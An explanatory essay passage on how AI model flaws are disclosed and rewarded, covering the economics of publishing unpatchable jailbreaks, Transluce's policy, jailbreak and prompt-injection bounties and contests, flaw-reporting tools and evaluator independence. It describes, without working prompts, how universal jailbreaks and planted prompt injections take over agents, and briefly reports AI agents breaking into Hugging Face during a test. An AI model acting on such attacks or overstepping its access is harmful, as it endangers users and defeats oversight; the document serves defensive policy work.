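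Models differ more sharply from software in how they can be repaired. A typical software flaw results from an isolated mistake, and a programmer can find the line and correct it. Usually nobody can say why a model failed on a particular input. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers had made little progress in over a decade of work on slightly altered images that fool classifiers. But results from the UK AI Security Institute in 2025 and FAR.AI in 2026 suggest that developers can make attacks much harder without a complete fix.

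A repair may not last, either. Once a programmer has fixed the login page, she can save the attack as an automatic test and run it on every later version. A developer can do the same with a jailbreak, but the model may pass because it has learned to refuse that one input while close variants still work. Transluce may therefore hold back some of its attack inputs when it reports a flaw, so that it can later check whether the developer has fixed the broader problem or only the reported examples.

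Different companies' models can also have the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues describe a method for extracting a model's training data. The researchers who discovered it told OpenAI, which patched its model, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Software companies that share code can also share a vulnerability, and a coordinator can warn them if it knows who uses the code. But AI developers that share no code may still train their models in similar ways and end up with the same weakness. Publishing an attack on one model can therefore expose companies that never had a chance to prepare, so it matters who receives the report.

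Finally, the developer may no longer control the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Sinha and colleagues point out that a developer can't mitigate a vulnerability in a model after releasing it this way. Old copies of ordinary programs also stay in use for years, but most of their owners would benefit from a patch. Somebody who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to install a better safeguard. A model that runs only on the developer's own computers is easier to protect than an ordinary program, because the developer can add a filter overnight without users having to install anything.

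### When there is no patch to buy

In the example of the vendor with a $300,000 patch, publication has a very different result if the flaw is in a model and no patch exists. Suppose again that a successful attack would do $10 million of damage, of which the developer would bear 20%, and that the chance of an attack in a given quarter is 5% if the flaw stays secret and 60% if somebody publishes it. The total expected damage each quarter is then $500,000 with secrecy and $6 million with publication. In the software example, the vendor paid for a patch to avoid its $1.2 million share of that loss. The model's developer faces the same loss but has no patch to buy, so publication adds $5.5 million of expected harm each quarter without getting the flaw fixed.

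The developer can still try to silence the finder. A software vendor would gain at most $200,000 by doing so, because it could patch the flaw for $300,000 and expects to lose $100,000 while the flaw stays secret. The developer would gain $1.1 million. A deadline therefore gives the developer little reason to repair the model and a strong reason to hire lawyers or offer to pay her to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

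A partial fix changes the result. Suppose the developer can spend $300,000 on a filter that stops three quarters of attacks. It won't build the filter while the flaw is secret, because that would save it only $75,000. If it expects publication, it will build the filter, which would then save it $900,000. The outcome then depends on whether the finder still publishes the method after the filter is built.

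| | Expected damage | Cost of filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method secret, no filter | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Method public, no filter | $6 million | $0 | $6 million |
| Method public, filter | $1.5 million | $300,000 | $1.8 million |
| Method secret, filter | $125,000 | $300,000 | $425,000 |

If the finder publishes regardless, the filter would have to stop about 97% of attacks for the total cost, including the filter, to fall below the $500,000 cost of silence. She does better by promising to publish only if the developer does nothing. A finder can publish with an easier conscience after a software patch than after a filter that stops most attacks, because the patch, unlike the filter, makes the details nearly harmless to users who have installed it.

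The developer may not believe her promise, because carrying it out would do $5.5 million of extra damage, mostly to other people, and a finder who cares about those people will hesitate. She can make a more believable threat by saying she will publish how badly the model did but not the method. If that news would cost the developer more than $300,000 in sales, building the filter to prevent it would be worthwhile. FAR.AI's leaderboard puts some of this pressure on developers by publishing what it would cost to break each model.

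Switching products after such news protects customers if they are the ones at risk. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to people who ask innocent questions, and the expected harm is again $500,000 a quarter. Publishing the flaw doesn't help an attacker, because there isn't one. If 40% of the users move to a safer chatbot, the harm falls to $300,000 even if the developer changes nothing. With a jailbreak, the person at risk is often a stranger whom the chatbot's user means to harm. That stranger gains nothing when honest customers leave, and criminals learn from the news which model to try.

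The figures also depend on the flaw staying secret. If the chance that somebody exploits it is 5% a quarter, the chance over three years is 46%, and AI may make rediscovery much faster. If attackers already know the method, publishing it does little further damage and warns everyone else. Some jailbreaks do little harm whether or not they are published. Sinha and colleagues report the criticism that researchers often don't check whether an attacker could find the same content with a web search.

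### Transluce's two categories

Transluce published its policy on 27 August 2026, and it deals with these differences by sorting flaws into two categories. A security vulnerability must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- it is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable,
- malicious people could exploit it to do concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help, and
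- a specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Ordinary software flaws generally qualify. Transluce also includes a "small minority" of safeguard weaknesses, which are severe because they involve dangers such as biological or cyber attacks, or because they apply broadly, like universal jailbreaks. Most other problems are behavioural flaws, including flattery, deception, manipulation, hate speech and harm to users' mental health.

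Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before telling the public. If the system is already publicly available, Transluce normally discloses the flaw publicly within 60 days of telling the developer. The two can agree on a longer wait if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. Project Zero will adopt the same 60-day limit in February 2027.

Transluce decides case by case whether to give a developer advance notice of a behavioural flaw, and whether to disclose the flaw at all. It considers whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. So the lack of a fix can be a reason to publish sooner. If a chatbot encourages delusions and nobody knows how to stop it, waiting 60 days gains nothing, while parents and patients could use the warning at once. As in the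 example of bad medical advice, publication helps the people at risk, and there is no attacker to benefit.

Universal jailbreaks fit this scheme badly. Transluce calls them security vulnerabilities, but that category requires a specific and feasible fix, which many jailbreaks don't have. One could count a new filter as the fix, although it might only make attacks harder. If a filter doesn't count, the most dangerous jailbreaks would not qualify as security vulnerabilities when they were hardest to fix. It would be more consistent to define the category by severity and by whether warning the developer first would reduce harm, and to consider separately how much to publish.

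An exception for hazardous information would probably cover the worst cases. Transluce may withhold anything whose disclosure would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as specific help with making chemical or biological weapons. It singles out models with published weights, because they may be impossible to patch. It may also give the developer more detail than it gives the public. The deadline therefore doesn't commit Transluce to publishing a working jailbreak as soon as the 60 days are up, and a developer that knows this has less to fear from it.

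Another exception covers tests that Transluce carries out with special access under a contract. A non-disclosure agreement may prevent Transluce from following its own policy, and Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of the policy within such limits. This exception could matter a good deal, because evaluators with the closest access to a model may find its most serious flaws.

Transluce may also give no advance notice to a company that has shown a pattern of retaliating against researchers or evaluators, or that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy that offers safe harbour. This gives developers a practical reason to promise researchers protection, which open letters and requests had not given them.

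Publishing a fixable flaw without notice would embarrass the developer, though it would also leave users exposed until the fix was ready. The policy doesn't define what counts as a pattern of retaliation, and one closed account might not be enough. Transluce says only that it "may" withhold notice, so it can still warn a hostile developer when lives are at stake. The threat to withhold notice is most useful for behavioural flaws, because users lose little if the developer learns of the problem at the same time they do.

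### A weakness in the mathematics

Security researchers have also had to deal with an unpatchable flaw. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. In the notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency credited AI companies with coming forward to "responsibly disclose" discoveries that affected some cryptography in use.

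Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies had reported them to the US government and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They didn't think the public was in immediate danger.

This case resembles a flaw in a model. No programmer can correct the mathematics, and many companies' products rely on the same algorithms. There was also no single vendor to notify, the same problem CERT/CC had when it published its notice about image classifiers. The case differs in that nobody disputes that broken encryption is a failure. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the technical head of Britain's National Cyber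 Security Centre, called the discovery new and "valid". He had learned of it through classified channels.

Anthropic had been much more open about other findings. In July it published the attacks on HAWK and the reduced form of AES, neither of which affected a system in production. On 30 November it published results about the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, and outside cryptographers judged that these did not threaten anything in use. It had also just shortened its deadlines for ordinary software flaws. The company published quickly when a patch was feasible or nobody was at risk, and withheld its methods when people depended on something that would take years to replace. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework would have led to much the same decisions. In 2020 they had listed cryptography and nuclear security among the fields that were more cautious than computer security.

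Defenders could act without knowing the methods because a replacement was ready. The cryptography engineer Valsorda's (2026) *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* recommends moving to two published standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. About 70% of British Internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse, and many people would get it through automatic updates. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their migrations forward by years, to the first half of 2027. A company with an easily jailbroken model has no comparable standard to adopt, though it can switch to a model that has done better in tests.

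Withholding the details still had a drawback. Valsorda had to infer from the NSA's recommendations that the trouble probably lay in 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of algorithms. He thought RSA, another widely used system, might do as a stopgap, but Matthew Prince, the head of the Internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that RSA was affected too. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that such guesswork encourages panic, and that a rushed migration could be expensive and take important systems offline. Axios (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they could with enough computing power. Outsiders can't tell how that fits with the companies' own announcement.

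The government could have named the algorithms and kept the methods secret, which would have helped engineers decide what to replace first. But it would also have told attackers, some of whom have capable AI models, where to look. The two companies reached their findings separately, and they pointed out that laboratories outside America are doing research too. Waiting is also risky, because the NSA believes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and no future patch can protect those messages.

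A software vendor that receives a report normally has no use for the flaw except to fix it. The NSA protects American systems, but it also breaks other countries' codes, and it had kept EternalBlue for years. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the agency has stopped the companies' research on cryptography and wants a "first look" at future findings. According to Axios, the government and the companies had been talking privately since the summer, so the silence probably lasted longer than the 60 days Transluce would normally allow. The companies have given no date for publishing their methods.

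## Bounties for jailbreaks and safety failures

AI developers at first treated the lack of a direct fix as a reason not to pay for jailbreaks. In April 2023, OpenAI (2023) opened a bug bounty on Bugcrowd, with rewards from $200 for minor security flaws to $20,000 for exceptional ones. *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (Pringle, 2023) reported that hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws within 24 hours. Anyone who got ChatGPT to produce something harmful had to report it through a separate form, outside the bounty. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

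The exclusion also saved OpenAI from an open-ended bill. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, recalled that as late as September 2024, clever testers could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Even if each jailbreak had earned only $200, hunters could have kept submitting close variants of old ones for as long as OpenAI kept paying.

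### What 264 vendors accept

Two years later, few AI companies had policies that accepted reports of jailbreaks. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined how 264 companies that make AI products handle reports of flaws. They took the companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched each company's website, the main bounty platforms and search engines for a way to report a flaw. They found none for 96 companies (36%). About 40% ran a bounty, but only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some common kinds of AI flaw.

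| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Getting at data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model's design or weights) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

These are small numbers, and a company that doesn't mention AI may still accept a report. The maker of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, had patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy didn't mention such flaws. But the pattern makes sense, because vendors welcome reports of attacks that expose customers' data or the vendor's own intellectual property, and a jailbreak usually exposes neither. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". Other companies said that the model was behaving as expected, that nobody had shown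 a security impact, or that they couldn't reproduce the result.

The study takes its title from Google's policy, which calls abuse risks "often inherent to product features" and sends reports of them to a separate channel. A developer can't remove a chatbot's ability to write persuasive fraudulent letters without damaging its ability to write legitimate ones. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects the maker of a spell checker to stop it from correcting abusive messages. On this view, AI differs from older software mainly in how much harm people expect the vendor to prevent.

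This is a good reason not to pay for every unpleasant answer. It is weaker when a developer has trained its model to refuse certain requests and told the public so, because a jailbreak then shows that a safety feature has failed. It also leaves out many of the problems people complain about. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 incidents in a public database involving companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database relies on news coverage, so it probably exaggerates the share of newsworthy failures. Piao and colleagues want vendors to track these problems and share data with outside researchers, but they don't ask vendors to pay for the reports.

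### Prizes for universal jailbreaks

It is easier to run a bounty for universal jailbreaks than for ordinary ones because universal jailbreaks are rare and a developer can test for them. The test is whether the jailbreak gets answers to every question on a fixed list of forbidden ones.

Anthropic already ran an invitation-only bounty with HackerOne for safety problems in its released models. In 2024 it began offering up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in areas such as chemical and biological weapons, and gave participants early access to safeguards it hadn't yet deployed. The safeguards were filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which follow a list of principles about what content to allow. Anthropic gave the testers ten questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got detailed answers to all of them. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or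 more trying, and none found a universal jailbreak.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a demonstration version with eight levels online. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another with one that was borderline universal, and two more by using several separate jailbreaks. Together with the earlier bounty, this result shows that a few thousand hours without a winner is limited evidence that a safeguard will hold. The two results don't show that open contests find more than closed ones, because the filters had changed between them. Later in 2025 Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 and had participants attack an updated version of the filters.

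Anthropic ran another outside bounty before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. SecurityWeek reported that testers spent over 1,000 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak. Soon after the launch, a researcher announced that he had broken the model. Anthropic replied that some of his examples hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Another bounty programme, 0DIN, announced that it already had 11 jailbreaks that worked on the model. 0DIN makes its money from such findings. Its claim could be true without contradicting Anthropic, because the 11 jailbreaks may not have been universal.

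That June, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Anthropic said the incident had exposed the lack of a consistent way to judge jailbreaks, according to Quartz (2026). With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began work on a scale that would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it adds to what an attacker can do,
- how many kinds of task it helps with,
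- how easily someone could use it to do harm, and
- how easily other people could discover it.

Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme where security researchers can submit possible jailbreaks that would help with cyberattacks. With an agreed scale, a company could pay for a serious jailbreak even if it worked on only one subject. Researchers also need someone to answer them. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) carried a complaint, told only from the researcher's side, that Anthropic had ignored his emails and that a jailbreak he had found still worked.

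OpenAI limited its own prizes for universal jailbreaks to dangerous biology and chemistry. For its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), the company invited testers from a vetted list and took applications from others with experience in red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants had to give their affiliation and track record and submit a 150-word plan. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that, from a fresh chat, got the ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of the company's questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. Entrants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

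OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same rewards under the same agreement, but the winning prompt also had to avoid setting off the company's moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the ten questions to five. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. It didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had won an earlier round. It may have raised the reward because nobody could find a universal jailbreak for $25,000, or because somebody had and it wanted to attract more people with that skill. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and the two have very different implications for the safety of OpenAI's models.

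### OpenAI's public safety bounty

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty to the public for problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It mostly covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing the web or sending email. A prompt injection qualifies if an attacker's text can take over a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak private information. OpenAI also accepts reports of leaks of its proprietary information and ways to evade its account controls, such as bans.

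Jailbreaks remain out of scope, except in the private biology bounty and similar campaigns. OpenAI's example is a jailbreak that makes the model use rude language or repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its list if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It therefore still pays mainly for problems it can fix, as it did in 2023, but it now accepts that some safety failures are fixable.

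A prompt injection must also work at least 50% of the time. This rule gives triagers a clear test for a system that behaves partly at random, but it doesn't measure danger very well. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time and is on a web page that 1,000 people's agents read. It would take over about 200 agents, yet it wouldn't qualify. For attacks near the threshold, the result also depends on luck. If an attack's true success rate is exactly 50% and a triager tries it ten times, there is about a 38% chance that it will succeed fewer than five times.

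Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reports that the top reward was $7,500 and that OpenAI paid for two findings in the first few days, at an average of $500. The company's older security bounty had by then rewarded 417 findings, and its recent payments averaged about $590, so the typical hunter earned little from either programme.

The gap between the two programmes' top rewards has since widened. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards for security flaws, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. An ordinary critical flaw in a core product can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The new rewards and bonuses don't apply to jailbreaks or harmful answers.

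| Finding | Who may enter | OpenAI's top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional security flaw | The public | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| Universal jailbreak for biology | Vetted testers who sign a non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |
| Reliable takeover of someone's agent | The public | $7,500 at launch in March 2026 |
| Jailbreak with no demonstrable harm | Nobody | Nothing |

### Gray Swan's contests

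A contest can pay for ordinary successes without unlimited spending, because the organiser fixes the total prize money beforehand. Gray Swan has held public contests on its platform, the Arena, since September 2024. In October 2026 it relaunched the Arena with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI developer Reflection AI. Contestants planted prompt injections in material for AI agents to read, such as web pages and forum posts. Gray Swan released new scenarios every week until 2 November.

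The agents work in simulated environments, so a successful attack doesn't harm anyone. Gray Swan watches for signs that an agent is escaping, and a human contestant has to direct each agent. Contestants who let an agent run out of control are banned from future contests too. In the public Arena, everyone attacks models with the safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for developers, sometimes with the safeguards off. It vets the participants in these private arenas and has them sign non-disclosure agreements.

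Unlike most bounties, a contest records failed attempts. Gray Swan (2025) published totals from a month-long challenge with the UK AI Security Institute in which contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave in 44 specific ways. About 62,000 (3.4%) worked. The prizes came to $171,800, less than $3 per successful attack. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, so a developer's reputation couldn't affect which models they tried hardest to break. As with the 2023 contest in Las Vegas, the success rate is a poor measure of how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

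In a later contest, attackers had to take over an agent without its user noticing. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and that every model failed at least once. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) then analysed the results in a public paper. Their co-authors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, so developers helped to analyse attacks on their own models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes the American institute, called such contests a "unique way" to assess how well AI systems withstand attack.

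However, Gray Swan isn't independent of the companies whose models it tests. Some of them sponsor the prizes, and Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises the Arena to developers who want to test models before release. Gray Swan therefore has a reason to avoid embarrassing its customers, though it did publish the finding that all 13 models had failed.

The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people can do the work now, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. The new Arena therefore offers beginners exercises and certificates, and Gray Swan invites its best contestants to work on tests for its clients. Like software bounties, the Arena gives most participants practice and a little money, and gives a few a way into paid work.

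### What the rewards leave out

Prizes for universal jailbreaks are cheap for developers. The 2013 study of Chrome's and Firefox's bounties estimated that employing a security researcher cost about $500 a day. At that rate, the 3,000 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's first set of filters would have cost about $187,500. Anthropic had offered $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and didn't have to pay it. Software companies also get unpaid work from hunters who find nothing, but when every hunter fails, an AI developer can cite those hours as evidence that its safeguards are strong.

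That evidence applies only to people who would enter for the money on offer. Someone who could sell a jailbreak for more elsewhere, or who wanted to use it, might not enter. Hunters who don't expect to come first may also stay away, since OpenAI's full reward goes only to the first universal jailbreak.

Bounties also steer researchers towards failures that a company can easily score. A triager can check whether a prompt gets answers to all ten questions, or count how often an agent follows a stranger's instructions. It is harder to score a chatbot that slowly encourages a lonely user's delusions, or one that rates job applicants from one group slightly lower than others. No single transcript would prove either failure, so a researcher might need hundreds of conversations and a careful comparison. She could spend months on the work and find that no bounty covered it, while a colleague earned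 $50,000 for one prompt.

A few programmes have tried to pay for failures that are harder to score. Piao and colleagues found that some companies offered rewards for biased output, and that the travel company Skyscanner gave hunters an example query for testing its AI for bias. At DEF CON in 2025, Gray Swan offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that most impressed its judges. But judges who reward ingenuity may overlook a dull failure that affects millions of people. For slow or statistical harms, a grant or salary would probably work better than a bounty, because it pays for months of work whatever the researcher finds.

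Large rewards still make sense for jailbreaks that could help with biological weapons, because a single success could kill many people. That danger is also the companies' reason for secrecy. A tester who published a winning prompt and the model's answers could give other people a working method and dangerous instructions, perhaps long before the developer had a better filter. A non-disclosure agreement is easier to justify here than for a login page flaw that has already been fixed.

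However, OpenAI's agreement covers all findings and communications, not just dangerous details. A tester who broke the safeguards apparently couldn't even tell the public that he had done so, or that OpenAI had been slow to respond. If his prompt also worked on another company's model, the agreement might prevent him from warning that company. The announcements give no end date for the secrecy. A tester who finds the same jailbreak without joining the program can discuss it publicly, but he gives up the chance of $50,000 and may lose his account.

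A developer can publish much of this without helping an attacker. Anthropic let HackerOne report how many teams beat its February 2025 challenge. OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports while testing the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that some led to engineering fixes. OpenAI could publish similar figures for its biology bounty and keep the prompts and answers secret.

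## Who receives AI flaw reports and who may evaluate

A researcher who finds a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement can warn every company whose models it works on, but has to contact each one separately. Someone who finds a software flaw that affects several vendors can report it to CERT/CC, whereas AI developers each run their own reporting channels. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. AI researchers asked Longpre and colleagues more than once where to report a flaw that affected several developers, and the answer was often that they had to fill in several forms, each with different questions.

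### A standard report and a place to send it

Thirty-four authors from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy proposed a three-part remedy in 2025. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

Researchers would fill in a standard AI Flaw Report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy the flaw violates. If the flaw is in a model's output, the researcher would also state how often relevant prompts produce the flawed output.

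Developers would offer a safe harbour similar to the one researchers proposed in 2024, and bounties that cover safety as well as security. They would also let people report anonymously and still exchange messages with the company while it works on a fix. Many companies offer only an email address, which doesn't allow anonymous follow-up.

Finally, a Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including suppliers of training data, developers, and websites that host models. This is probably the hardest part to build. Companies often put someone else's model into a product without telling the public, so nobody has a complete list of whom to warn. CERT/CC had the same difficulty with its notice about image classifiers. Sharing details of a flaw before anyone has a fix is also more dangerous when the flaw affects many models.

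### One form, many recipients

Longpre and colleagues later built FLARE-AI, an open-source system for writing and sending such reports. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Between June and August 2025, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and HackerOne. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

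Nine of the 12 systems allowed public disclosure, but only three let the reporter stay anonymous. The forms had between seven and 53 fields.

| Where the report goes | Systems covered | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bounty on Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's programme on HackerOne | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
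| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE's AI threat database, ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

People are more likely to finish a short form, but it may leave out what the triager needs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the reporter reached it, because the same model may behave differently on its own website and inside another company's product. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for either of these details. Recipients also said they need to know whether the reporter has already gone public or is about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked about this.

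Reporters using FLARE-AI first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI directs them to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next.

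She can then download the finished report and handle it herself, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy. Or she can send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. If she has named a model, the software adds the relevant organisations to the list of recipients. Their programs can read the report's format, so nobody has to retype it.

Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them sooner. They consulted mostly North American and European organisations, and they expect that large companies will find it easier than small ones to connect their systems.

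FLARE-AI also delivers reports without coordinating what happens next. Unlike vendors in a CERT/CC case, developers who receive the same report through FLARE-AI have no common publication date, so the first to announce a fix may alert attackers before the others are ready. Each extra recipient could also leak the report. If each of 12 recipients had a 2% chance of leaking it before there was a fix, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22%. A leak hardly matters if the report is about a chatbot's biased answers, but the risk might be a good reason to tell fewer companies about a universal jailbreak.

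The best argument for a coordination centre is that somebody has to make that judgement. An existing organisation might be able to serve as the centre. CERT/CC and MITRE helped to develop FLARE-AI, and Longpre and colleagues want such coordinators to handle more AI flaws.

### What outsiders can't test

People outside a company usually report flaws in products it has already released. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that "red teaming" now mostly means testing something already built, though it once also covered challenging a plan before anyone carried it out. They say AI companies mostly have people attack a finished model and pay too little attention to how it will work with other software, its users and the organisation around it.

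Majumdar and colleagues propose that red teams examine seven stages in the life of an AI system, from the first idea to its retirement. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During design, it would look for ways people might game the system or come to rely on it too much. Attacking the model would be only part of the work. The team would include engineers, policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field where the company plans to use the system.

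They don't compare the results of the two approaches, but an incident in July 2026 supports their case. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have caught the problem by testing a finished model, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo wanted to work inside AI companies, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But an uninvited researcher can't read a company's monitoring records or test a model that only its employees can use.

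### Who counts as independent

AI companies therefore have to give outside evaluators access, and they usually choose which ones. In a keynote at a Princeton CITP workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised the standard practice, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Letting a company pick a friendly evaluator isn't much better than letting it grade itself.

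Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. On 4 December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page calls a "standard and checklist". It sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, including rules on evaluators' jobs at AI companies and ownership by a developer's competitors. Evaluators can also use it to tell readers about the conditions they worked under.

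In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out requirements for evaluators who work inside an AI company. More than 100 people signed this open letter. At a minimum,

- no leading AI company should own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it,
- no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds,
- the evaluator should keep full editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest, and
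- each company should take in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.

The letter appears to allow a flat fee for the evaluation itself, but an evaluator paid the same whatever it finds may still worry about getting the next contract.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, attacks AEF-1 on this point among others. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister and persuades their father to invest. The man gives his sister his shares, leaves the company and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

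The example is deliberately absurd, but Bak-Coleman (2026) thinks the forum's members have similar ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* points to funding from the effective altruism movement and to people who move between AI companies, charities and evaluators. These ties give evaluators conflicts of interest, but they don't show that any evaluator has softened a report. In a young field, the people who know how to test advanced models have often worked for the companies that make them. Security consultants had conflicts of interest too. For example, @stake fired Dan Geer after he criticised Microsoft, a client of the firm.

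*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to financial auditing. Auditors would examine the whole AI company, including its computer security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. They would report their results at one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in the audit.

At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most advanced AI. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or at level 4, where the auditor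 could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. They think an audit's findings should expire once the company changes something the findings depended on. Several of the authors work for organisations that could be paid for such audits, including Apollo, Transluce and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. They admit that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

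Who should pay evaluators is still unsettled. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Such a body could free evaluators from having to please the companies they evaluate, but accreditation, like the vetting of researchers, might also shut out people without credentials.

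### Six people at Anthropic

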